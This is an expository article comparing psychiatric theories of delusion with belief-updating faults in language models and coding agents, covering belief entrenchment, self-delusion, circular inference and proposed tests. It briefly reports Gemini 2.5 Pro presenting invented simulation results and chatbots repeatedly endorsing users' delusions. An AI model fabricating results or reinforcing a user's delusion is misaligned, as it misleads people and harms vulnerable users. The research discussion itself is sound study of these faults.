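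The proposed reconciliation is that priors can be too weak at one level of processing and too strong at another. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* describes a version in which priors weaken in early perception, perhaps most in the early stages of illness, while higher-level learned beliefs gain precision and come to dominate. The weak low-level priors would explain how a delusion starts, and the strong high-level priors would explain why it persists. Sterzer and colleagues add that priors in different senses need not change together. *Models of persecutory delusions* cites a study that partly supports the reconciliation, since delusion-prone people made less use of experimental priors in a perceptual task but not in a cognitive one.

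The reconciliation is plausible, but it can fit almost any finding by assigning it to a suitable level or stage. Testing it would require measuring both levels in the same people as their illness develops. *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events*, a review from September 2026, still treats strong and weak priors as hypotheses.

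The accounts make different predictions about how the order of evidence affects an agent. Suppose the agent updates after every item, using each posterior as the next prior. With an α of 0.8, an item loses a fifth of its weight at each later update, so the latest evidence counts most. With an α of 1.2, it gains a fifth each time, so the earliest evidence counts most. The reconciliation predicts a mixture, in which the agent overreacts to a single odd log line but then holds too firmly to the explanation it built from that line.

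### Belief entrenchment and the Martingale Score

These tests require an experimenter who knows how strong the evidence is, and for most real questions nobody does. Researchers can still check a consequence of Bayes' theorem, which is that a rational person cannot expect her belief to move in a particular direction. If she expected it to rise, for example, she should already have raised it.

For example, Anna thought there was a 20% chance that her colleague was angry. She should expect silence 24% of the time, which would raise her belief to 50%, and a greeting 76% of the time, which would lower it to about 10.5%. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 20%, the same as her starting belief. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

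He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure of belief entrenchment, the tendency to update towards the belief one already holds, whatever the evidence. They plot the change in belief against the prior belief over many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose an agent begins with beliefs of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions and ends with 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. The changes are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points, so the change rises by 2 points for every 10 points of prior belief, a slope of 0.2. If the agent's beliefs had instead risen 10 points from 20% and 80% and fallen 10 points from 40% and 60%, the score would be zero, even though the beliefs moved further.

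The researchers scored six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events, responded to opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o, as judge, then gave a probability for each step of the reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type had a positive slope.

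| Type of question | Average slope per step | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | Yes |
| Paper review | 0.086 | Yes, but a noisy human decision |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | No |

These slopes are per step, so their effects can compound. A belief that began 10 points from the neutral point would be about 14 points from it after ten steps at a constant slope of 0.037, and about 27 points from it at a constant slope of 0.103.

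Debate largely removed the effect in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed reliably from zero. DeepSeek R1 showed less entrenchment than the other models, which were similar to one another. Like most leading models now, R1 was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, so the averages may overstate the problem in current systems.

Prompts had surprisingly little effect. The average slope was 0.072 when the prompt told the model to question its opinion, 0.075 with no such prompt and 0.082 when it told the model to argue only for its existing belief. With step-by-step reasoning, only three slopes were negative, and all three came from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. Perhaps beliefs already near 0% or 100% had no room to move further. Whatever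 the reason, the score was measuring something besides entrenchment.

Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to one slightly worse. They could not show the same relation for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy against.

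### What else can move the slope

A positive slope may come from inaccurate starting beliefs rather than bad updating. The martingale property concerns what a person expects under her own probabilities, but the score averages over what actually happened, so it tests her starting beliefs and her updating together.

Suppose an underconfident forecaster says 40% for events that happen 30% of the time and 60% for events that happen 70% of the time. For each event, she then receives a report that is right 80% of the time and updates by Bayes' theorem. Her average belief moves from 40% to 36.5% for the first group of events and from 60% to 63.5% for the second. The slope of her change in belief against her prior belief is 0.35, several times the averages in the table, even though she made every update correctly. If she were overconfident, the same effect would make the slope negative, which could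 hide real entrenchment.

Underconfidence alone cannot explain the forecasting results of the more entrenched models. An underconfident forecaster still leans the right way, so she should beat a constant answer of 50%, but these models did worse than that. The same check is impossible for the r/ChangeMyView questions, where the average slope was highest, because they have no known outcome.

Noise in the measured prior lowers the measured slope. If the judge's first reading is too high by chance, an accurate second reading looks like a fall in belief. Suppose an agent's real prior beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and the judge's readings of them have an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured priors then have a variance of 400 + 100 = 500. An agent that updates perfectly has a measured slope of −100/500 = −0.2, and an agent with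 a true slope of 0.25 has a measured slope of zero.

Noise of this kind makes the positive results more credible because it pulls them downward. The noise was probably not negligible, since other judges' readings, including those of two people, correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88. But GPT-4o rated all the steps in a single response, so an error may have carried over from one step to the next, which would weaken the downward pull.

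The study instructed the judge to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after reading each step. The score therefore measures how the model's reasoning changes a reader's estimate, which may differ from how the model's own answer would have changed. The study found that models' reasoning tends to push them further in the direction they already leaned. But it supplied no new outside evidence as the model reasoned, so it did not test whether models would maintain a belief despite a contrary fact, as the definition of delusion requires.

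### Bayesian updating in language models

Several studies from 2026 gave models evidence and compared their answers with an exact calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built artificial worlds in which a model had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from up to six experiments. The prompt contained every probability the model needed. Without a reasoning phase, the models' answers soon diverged widely from the correct posterior. Newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, the best models' answers were nearly exact.

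A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run a simulation, so it reported invented results. When the researchers let it write and run code, it came close to the right answer. Most of the failure arose because it couldn't run code, though an engineer who saw only the invented results might suspect a disorder of belief.

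The same study checked whether models' beliefs were consistent. If someone gives a 60% chance to an event and a 50% chance to its opposite, a bookmaker can sell them a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1. When models answered related questions in separate conversations, they contradicted themselves in this way more than 50% of the time for most models and tests. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Many of these beliefs changed from one conversation to the next, whereas a delusion is supposed to be fixed.

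The order of the evidence should not affect a Bayesian's final belief, but it often affects a language model's. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put one piece of evidence at four positions among neutral padding and found that, in four models, it moved the stated belief further when it came first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 also favored evidence that came first, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold with the presentation. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model could end with different beliefs after seeing the same observations in a different order, while a standard statistical method always reached the same result.

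*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated the likelihoods before or after the prior and posterior. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that models were partly insensitive to the order of evidence from historical London trials, which was presented with either the prosecution's or the defence's strongest points first. The larger models' beliefs also correlated moderately with a Bayesian estimate.

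An agent that forms a belief and then revises it will favor early evidence if α is above 1, meaning that it overweights its prior. A language model that receives all the evidence in one prompt may instead favor early evidence because it gives more weight to text near the beginning. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could print the items in one order and label them with dates in another, or supply them over several turns and ask for a probability after each. If the effect depends only on an item's position in the prompt, an overweighted prior is not needed to explain it.

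### The weight behind a belief

Two people can give the same probability but differ greatly in how easily they would change it. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in 2 tosses and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. Someone with no earlier opinion about either coin would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both. One more head would raise that estimate to 60% for the first coin but only to 51% for the second.

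In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in language models. They define a belief's content as the current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They told each model about 64 coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as a summary of the counts, then added 16 new tosses and recorded how far the estimate moved. An ideal reasoner would treat the sequence and the summary as the same evidence and give each a weight of 64 tosses.

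Nine openly available models weighted the sequence as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When some of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they weighted the old evidence as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both forms as close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the sequence.

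The researchers suggest that these models store no count of the evidence behind a belief and instead work out its weight each time from the text in their context. When software replaces a long session with a summary, the agent may therefore give the same answer but become much easier or harder to persuade. Someone investigating a stubborn agent should test it with both the original record and the summary before attributing the stubbornness to its prior.

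The result also makes it hard to describe a model as having weak or strong priors. When asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, Qwen3-32B treated 64 tosses as worth 24 if it saw the sequence and 128 if it saw the summary. When asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, it treated them as worth 53 and 42. A precision parameter fitted to one of these conditions would be wrong for the others.

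Training can make belief updating more consistent. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model that recommended flights by learning a customer's preferences. The version trained on the choices of an ideal Bayesian assistant matched that assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the customer's true choices. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version.

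The team then estimated each version's beliefs about the customer from its internal activity. The version trained on true choices held more information than it used in its recommendations, so part of its fault was in how it acted on its beliefs. With a patient, researchers normally have to infer from behaviour whether the fault is in the beliefs or in how the patient acts on them.

### Whether any of this resembles delusion

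Departing from Bayes' theorem is not enough to make a belief a delusion, and may not be necessary. *Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) simulated an agent that updated optimally according to its own model of the world but could still develop delusions when that model was wrong. An agent could therefore pass every test of updating and still hold a fixed false belief.

None of the language-model findings fits one account of delusion while excluding the others. The standard weak-prior account predicts overreaction to slight evidence, but when the model answered without reasoning, it sometimes overreacted and sometimes underreacted. Entrenchment and the preference for early evidence resemble strong priors, but these experiments did not rule out underconfidence or position in the text as explanations. Many of the errors shrank or disappeared when the model wrote out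 its working, which suggests an unfinished calculation rather than a lasting change in how it weighs evidence.

A closer match would need an experiment at two levels. The experimenter would show an agent a series of ambiguous log lines and record how strongly it reacts to each one, then present good evidence against the explanation it has formed and record how much it revises that explanation. An otherwise identical copy without the suspect training or session would provide the baseline. If the agent overreacted to the log lines and underreacted to the later evidence relative to the copy, and did so across several formats, it would show the pattern that the reconciliation predicts for people.

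## Testing whether an agent treats its own output as evidence

An agent can weigh evidence correctly and still reach a false belief if it counts the same evidence twice, or counts something that isn't evidence. Suppose a coding agent guesses that a bug is in the database code and writes the guess down. The guess is then in its context, alongside the error logs and the user's messages. If the agent treats the guess as a finding, it will become more confident without having learned anything.

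Circular inference explains psychosis as a process in which a signal returns to its source and is counted as new. In self-delusion, an agent mistakes its own action or statement for evidence about the world. These are probably the closest formal match between a theory of psychosis and a fault in AI systems, although they are different faults.

### Evidence that comes back

Suppose Anna has no opinion about whether her colleague is angry, and then sees something that is four times as likely if the colleague is angry as if not. She should now be 80% sure. She tells Ben, who has no evidence of his own and so adopts her odds of 4 to 1. When Ben says he thinks so too, Anna treats his opinion as independent and multiplies his odds by the 4 to 1 from her own observation, which gives 16 to 1. She tells Ben the new odds, he repeats them back, and she multiplies by 4 again to get 64 to 1. She is now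 98% sure because she has counted one observation three times.

Ben could prevent this by telling Anna everything he knows except what she told him. He would then have nothing to say, and she would stay at 80%. Belief propagation, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in a network, follows the same rule, as Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024) explain in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*. Each node in the network stands for one uncertain quantity. In log-odds, the message from node i to node j depends on

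Bᵢ − α Mⱼ→ᵢ

Here Bᵢ is all the information node i has gathered, Mⱼ→ᵢ is the message node j sent to node i, and α is 1 when the rule holds. If α is 0, node j gets its own message back in full.

In *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (2013), Jardri and Denève proposed that the brain breaks this rule in psychosis. Normally, a balance between excitation and inhibition stops rising sensory signals and descending predictions from feeding back into each other. When inhibition is too weak, the brain mistakes predictions for observations and observations for prior knowledge, and counts both repeatedly. The theory would explain hallucinations, overconfidence and "unshakable" beliefs about connections between unrelated events.

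Breaking the rule is not always harmful. Belief propagation gives exact answers only in networks without cycles. If Ben tells Carol and Carol tells Anna, Anna's own evidence comes back to her through Carol, which the rule doesn't prevent. Bouttier and colleagues tuned α and three similar parameters to cancel this returning evidence, and the adjusted algorithm was far more accurate than the original in networks with many cycles.

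### The Fisher task

*Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on 25 patients and 25 matched controls with a variant of the beads task. On each of 240 trials, participants first saw two baskets, whose relative size showed how much a fisher preferred each of two lakes. They then saw the lakes, which held red and black fish in opposite proportions, and a red fish that the fisher had caught. They marked on a scale how likely the fish was to have come from one lake or the other. The baskets supplied the prior, and the proportions of fish supplied the evidence.

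In log-odds, an ideal reasoner adds the information from the baskets and the fish, so a graph of the answers against the evidence from the fish should be a straight line with a slope of 1. Someone who only partly trusts that evidence should have a slope below 1. The patients' slopes were steeper than 1 where the evidence was weak, as if they had counted the fish more than once. The effect of the fish also depended on the baskets, which suggests that the two sources had contaminated each other.

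The researchers compared three models using a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for a better fit. Exact Bayesian inference scored 8,464, a model with adjustable trust in each source scored 5,293, and circular inference scored 1,220. Circular inference also fitted the healthy controls best, so moderate double-counting may be normal.

The patients differed from controls mainly in what the study calls ascending loops, in which people over-count what they see. Patients with stronger ascending loops tended to have more severe delusions (a correlation of 0.61) and hallucinations (0.47). With only 25 patients, the true correlation with delusions could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Descending loops, in which people mistake their expectations for observations, were no stronger in patients than in controls, but they were associated with emotional withdrawal and lack of spontaneity.

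This evidence is indirect, because the study infers double-counting from the shape of the curves. A β above 1 in Grether's formula also gives a steep slope, but the line would stay straight, whereas the patients' lines were curved. However, a response scale with fixed ends might also bend a steep line.

*Taking others into account* (2021) reports a similar result from a different task. Thirty-five patients and 40 controls guessed the colour of the next marble from a jar, using their own sample and the choices and confidence of four other people. A circular inference model again fitted the data best. Patients over-counted their own samples and gave too little weight to information from the other people. Over-counting correlated with most psychotic symptoms and with negative symptoms such as withdrawal, so the two studies differ on which symptoms it explains. The measure may still be fairly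 specific to psychosis, since *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* did not find the same increase in autism.

### Recognising one's own actions

A related theory of psychosis concerns how the brain recognises sensations it has caused. When the brain commands a movement, it sends a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to its sensory areas, which use it to predict what the movement will feel or sound like. These areas respond less to sensations that match the prediction.

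*A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes the usual test, in which participants repeat a syllable such as "ah" and later listen to a recording of themselves. The auditory cortex normally responds less to the live voice than to the recording. In more than a dozen studies, this difference was smaller in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of psychosis.

Frith used the efference copy to explain delusions of control, in which people feel that someone else is moving their body. One patient quoted in *Agency and Anxiety* felt "as if I were being steered around". If the copy fails, a person's own movement feels unexpected and seems to have an outside cause. *From Sensorimotor Inhibition to Freudian Repression* describes the same explanation for hallucinated voices, in which the voices are inner speech that the person does not recognise as their own.

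The failure can only be partial. *Implicit Timing as the Missing Link between Neurobiological and Self Disorders* cites experiments in which patients automatically corrected their movements when sensory feedback was distorted. It is unclear how far the theory extends beyond movement. *Agency and Anxiety* questions whether the theory can explain inserted thoughts, although Whitford and Ford report abnormal responses during inner speech, especially in patients who hear voices.

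### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind derived self-delusion without using either theory. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), they studied sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series. Developers can turn such a model into an agent by training it on recordings of an expert and then carrying out whatever action it predicts the expert would take next.

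In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew. From them, the model correctly learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random, and suppose it picks box 1. It then reads its own choice as it would read the expert's. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the choice, Bayes' theorem gives

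P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. But the choice was in effect a coin toss, so the probability should still be one half.

The expert's choice was evidence because her knowledge of the prize caused it, and nothing of the kind caused the model's choice. In the mathematics of causation, a choice like the model's is an intervention, written do(a). It cuts the link between the hidden cause and the action, so the model is equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize is:

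P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The model can still learn by looking in the box. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

### How a guess becomes a fixed belief

An expert who makes mistakes only slows the process down. Suppose the expert names the right box 90% of the time, and the agent imitating her names a box twice before it may look inside. Naming box 1 once raises the agent's belief that box 1 is right from 50% to 90%. The agent now expects the expert to name box 1 again with 82% probability, so it will probably do so itself. If it does, its belief rises to 99%.

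The agent has also become hard to correct. Suppose a sensor that is right 80% of the time now points to box 2. The agent should put the chance that the prize is in box 1 at 20%, but it only lowers its estimate to 95%.

Self-delusion can make an agent more confident even as it repeatedly fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among five slot-machine arms. The expert it imitated chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm paid out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. An agent that reads its own pull as the expert's counts the pull as 6-to-1 evidence that the arm is the best. If the arm pays nothing, that is only 3-to-1 evidence against. Each unrewarded pull therefore doubles the odds the agent gives that arm of being the best.

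When the agent treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of those, it pulled that arm in 19 of 20 rounds and received five payouts. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more of the arms and mostly settled on the best one in all three runs. A false belief caused the 19 pulls, and each pull strengthened that belief, though an observer might call the behavior compulsive. A reasoning model that repeats the same text may have a different fault.

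A language model can delude itself when the people who wrote its training text knew things that the text doesn't reveal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" when it has no information about who wrote a research paper. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and then repeat the claim with more confidence.

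### How self-delusion differs from the psychiatric theories

Ortega and colleagues briefly note the parallel with the efference copy. In both cases, a system has to mark an action as its own to avoid misinterpreting it. When this fails, the patient attributes their own movement to someone else, and the model similarly treats its own choice as an informed expert's.

However, the patient is wrong about who acted, while the model's error is about where the prize is and need not involve any belief about who chose the box. The corrections also differ, because an efference copy reduces the response to an action's expected effects, whereas treating an action as an intervention removes only the action itself from the evidence and keeps all its effects.

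Circular inference resembles self-delusion less closely. It counts existing evidence more than once, so without any evidence, odds of 1 to 1 stay at 1 to 1. This means it cannot turn a random guess into a belief, as self-delusion does. An experimenter can test for this difference by making an agent guess when it has no evidence. If its confidence in the guess then rises, circular inference is not the explanation.

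The difference also affects the Martingale Score. Suppose an agent gives box 1 an 80% chance and imitates the perfect expert. It names box 1 in 80% of cases and box 2 in the other 20%, and each time becomes certain of the box it named. Its average belief in box 1 stays at 80%, so it scores zero despite being completely deluded. If it always named the likelier box, the score would be positive. Circular inference also gives a positive score, because it pushes beliefs further in the direction they already lean.

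### When the fault cannot arise

Self-delusion can occur only when something the agent cannot see influenced the expert's actions. If the agent can see where the prize is, its own choice adds no information about the location, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it give the same answer. The effect is small when the agent can observe nearly everything the expert knew. A coding agent with the whole program and a clear error message in its context should be less vulnerable than one guessing about a server it can't inspect.

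Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the problem by design. Its designers do not treat the agent's actions as random events that need explaining, so the agent does not infer anything about the world from its own choices.

Sometimes an agent is right to treat its own action as evidence. If the agent puts the prize in a box itself, it can infer where the prize is from its choice of box. A coding agent that has successfully run a command to delete a file should believe that the file is gone. The agent's written conclusions can be evidence too. If it works out from a long log that the bug is in the database code, that conclusion, unlike a guess, still carries information from the log after the log drops out of its context.

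### Training a model on its own output

Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy in which an expert who knows the hidden facts watches the agent act. At each step the agent chooses an action, and then the expert reveals what she would have done. Training rewards the agent for having given the expert's action a high probability, whichever action it took. Recordings of an expert are not enough, because once the agent departs from a recorded action, the recording can't show what would have happened next.

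Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert at that stage. They trained a small neural network on games in which experts who knew the whole code opened a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed each time, so the network could learn only the fixed part. From the experts' games, it learned that a player who has flipped the last switches has opened the lock, and it predicted that the lock was open after its own guesses too.

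The researchers then trained the network on games it had played itself, marking each failed attempt as a failure. They measured the delusion as the distance between the network's predictions of success and the true probabilities, where zero is a perfect match. This distance fell from 1.39 to 0.18. If a lock were certain to stay shut, a model that predicted a 75% chance of it opening would score 1.39, and one that predicted a 16% chance would score 0.18.

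After training, the network opened the lock in 17.1% of games, about as often as before (16.3%). The training had corrected its predictions of success but had not given it the missing part of the code.

The failure labels were probably essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text enters its training data as ordinary text, the model will only confirm its delusions. Training a model on its own output helps when the model also learns how its guesses turned out.

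Developers usually train AI assistants partly on their own scored outputs, and Douglas and colleagues think this may already reduce self-delusion. Any reduction should be greatest where training could check the result, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. The padlock network had only three layers and played a toy game, so the experiment does not show how much self-delusion remains in a current agent.

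Douglas and colleagues also found a version of the mistake in which the model misjudges its own future play. In a card game of three rounds, three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Two-thirds of their winning games began with a heart, because few players who opened with a diamond went on to play two more. When asked for winning play, the model therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always follow an opening diamond with two more. It treats an opening diamond as the move of a player who will probably make a mistake later.

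### One statement from three speakers

An experimenter can test a current agent by changing who appears to have made a statement. Four identical copies of a coding agent read the same uninformative logs. Three of them also read the sentence "The bug is in the database code." The first sees it as its own earlier statement, the second as a message from the user, and the third as the output of a tool. Each of the four copies then gives the probability that the bug is in the database code rather than the network code. The experimenter repeats this many times.

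The experimenter must also specify how reliable each source of the statement is. The instructions could say that the agent and the user were guessing, and that the tool is right 85% of the time. If the statement initially had a 50% chance of being true, the agent should keep that estimate when the statement is its own guess or the user's, and raise it to 85% when the tool reports it.

If the agent answers 70% after its own guess but 50% after the user's, it is giving its own guess too much weight. If it answers 70% after both, it gives guesses too much weight in general, and self-delusion isn't needed to explain the error. Comparing speakers without known correct answers could mislead, because developers may have trained the model to defer to users or to trust tools.

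A small extension tests for double-counting. After reading the tool's report, the agent restates it in its own words and gives its probability again. If the figure rises from 85% to 97%, the agent has counted the report twice.

The agent should produce the guess itself, because a guess written by the experimenter may be one the agent would never have made, and that could change its answer. Some agents may also repeat a claim to stay consistent without relying on it, so the experimenter should record which file the agent opens first as well as the probability it states. Another variant would put the guess in a memory file without indicating who wrote it.

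Most chat systems mark which parts of a conversation the model wrote, so the agent usually has the information it needs to discount its own guesses. The test shows whether it uses that information.

### When a user and a chatbot repeat each other

Anna and Ben returned each other's claims. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users and chatbots can do the same with delusions. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot endorses it, and the user takes the endorsement as independent support. The user then restates the suspicion more firmly, and that statement enters the chatbot's context and shapes its next reply. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce one delusion.

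Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The researchers had told each copy what persona to adopt, so the simulation shows that such a loop can occur between language models but provides little evidence about people.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The logs contained 390,447 messages. A language model classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each endorsement raised the chance of later ones and how quickly the effect faded.

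| Influence | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life (later messages) | Average effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced chatbots, but the effect faded almost at once. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds of another endorsement. A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much worse.

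Much of the difference between the two averages probably arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions more often, so the effects accumulated. The two self-influences have similar strengths and half-lives, so the chatbot's large average does not mean that each of its messages had an unusually lasting effect on it.

The study cannot show that the messages caused one another. A conversation that stays on one delusional topic will contain endorsements close together even if no message influences the next. The labelling may have added to this clustering, because the language model read the three preceding messages when judging each one. The people in the sample had been seriously affected, and at least ten of them mainly used GPT-4o, an older model.

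Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately inducing delusions in people would be unethical, but an experimenter could test the chatbot's influence on itself without a user. The experimenter could take a donated conversation, replace one of the chatbot's endorsements with a neutral reply, and have the same model write its next message many times from each version. If endorsements are rarer after the neutral reply, the original endorsement was helping to cause later ones.

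A positive result could mean that the chatbot is treating its earlier endorsement as evidence, as in self-delusion, but it might also be keeping to a role or avoiding contradicting itself. Changing the apparent speaker of the endorsement, as in the coding test, would help to separate these explanations.

### What the psychiatric account adds

The efference copy adds little to the account of self-delusion, because the causal analysis alone explains why the agent becomes certain, predicts when it will not, and leads to a remedy.

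Self-delusion is also an imperfect match for circular inference. In self-delusion, the agent acts on its own expectation and then treats the action as an observation. The nearest human equivalent is a descending loop, but in the Fisher task delusions were associated with ascending loops. Finding self-delusion in an agent therefore wouldn't show that the agent has the fault Jardri and colleagues associate with delusions in people.

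Circular inference is more useful for a different fault, in which an agent counts real evidence again each time it restates that evidence. The prize-or-frog analysis does not measure this, but the Fisher task could be used to. An experimenter could vary the prior and the evidence separately over hundreds of trials, then estimate how much the agent trusts each source and how many times it counts each one. An agent that trusts a tool too much needs better information about the tool's reliability, while one that counts the tool's report three times needs a way to recognise its own restatements, such as a label linking each one to the original report.

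## Finding out why a false belief survives correction

A false belief can start for one reason and last for another. Suppose a coding agent tries to upload a file while a test server is down, and writes in its memory file that the server rejects uploads. The outage explains how the belief started, but not why the agent still avoids uploading a month later. The agent may have seen no successful upload since then, or it may have seen several and dismissed them. Either could also explain why a belief lasts if it began as self-delusion, with the agent treating its own guess as evidence.

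Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep false beliefs. The first, two-factor theory, is that they fail to evaluate their beliefs properly. The second, the auxiliary-hypothesis account, is that they may be evaluating their beliefs properly, because a person can reasonably blame contrary evidence on a side assumption rather than on the belief itself.

### An odd experience and a failure of evaluation

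The standard example in two-factor theory is the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. People normally show a stronger bodily response to a familiar face than to an unfamiliar one. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* explains that people with the delusion don't show this difference. A man may therefore recognise his wife's face but not feel that he knows her, and an impostor would explain the mismatch.

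The odd experience is the first factor. Max Coltheart, Martin Davies and other supporters of the theory argue that it cannot be the only one, because some patients have such experiences without becoming deluded, as *The Generative Adversarial Brain* notes. The second is a failure of the evaluation that would normally make a person reject an implausible idea. *The cognitive neuropsychology of delusions* argues that a bias is too weak to explain beliefs that withstand overwhelming counter-argument, so the evaluation system itself must have failed.

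Suppose the man would normally put the odds of an impostor at one to a million, and the missing feeling is a thousand times as likely with an impostor as with his wife. By Bayes' theorem, the odds should rise only to one to a thousand. If he ignores how rare impostors are, he will put the odds at a thousand to one in favour. McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, proposed this kind of bias as the second factor. It better explains why someone adopts a delusion than why they keep it, since a man who favours whatever fits the evidence best should change his mind when new evidence suggests the woman is his wife.

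Some researchers don't accept that there is a second factor. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* describes two-factor theory as probably the current orthodoxy but prefers a one-factor account, in which the odd experience is the only abnormality. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* points out that a reasoning bias should affect all of a person's beliefs, yet several patients show strikingly normal reasoning outside their delusion. It also finds that the delusion's tenacity is hard to explain with a one-factor account. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* argues that the two views conflict less than they seem to, because a single disturbance in prediction errors could underlie both the odd experience and the poor evaluation.

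On a one-factor account, the belief could persist because the experience recurs. Each time the man sees his wife, the feeling is missing again. An agent that rereads a false note at the start of every session is in a similar position.

### Blaming a side assumption

In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, which saved Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers found Neptune the next year. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, but Le Verrier died convinced that it did. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses these cases to show that the same method of protecting a belief can lead to a discovery or to an error.

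An observation normally tests a belief together with auxiliary hypotheses, the side assumptions that connect the belief to the observation. Suppose the coding agent is 90% sure that the server rejects uploads, and 60% sure that the upload log is accurate. The log then reports a successful upload. The belief and the assumption cannot both be true, but the agent could give up either. If the two were independent beforehand, and every other combination predicts the log entry equally well, the probabilities change as follows:

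| Server rejects uploads | Log is accurate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 54% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 36% | 78% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 13% |
| No | No | 4% | 9% |

The agent's belief that the server rejects uploads falls only from 90% to 78%, while its trust in the log collapses from 60% to 13%. For a belief h, an assumption a and an observation d that rules out their combination, the general formula, which Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, is

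P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

More entries from the same log will not help if one fault could have produced them all, because the agent has already concluded that the log must be wrong if the server rejects uploads. The agent needs evidence that depends on a different assumption. For example, if it is also 60% sure that a second, independent monitoring tool is reliable, a contrary report from that tool lowers its belief from 78% to 59%, and another from a third such source lowers it to 37%.

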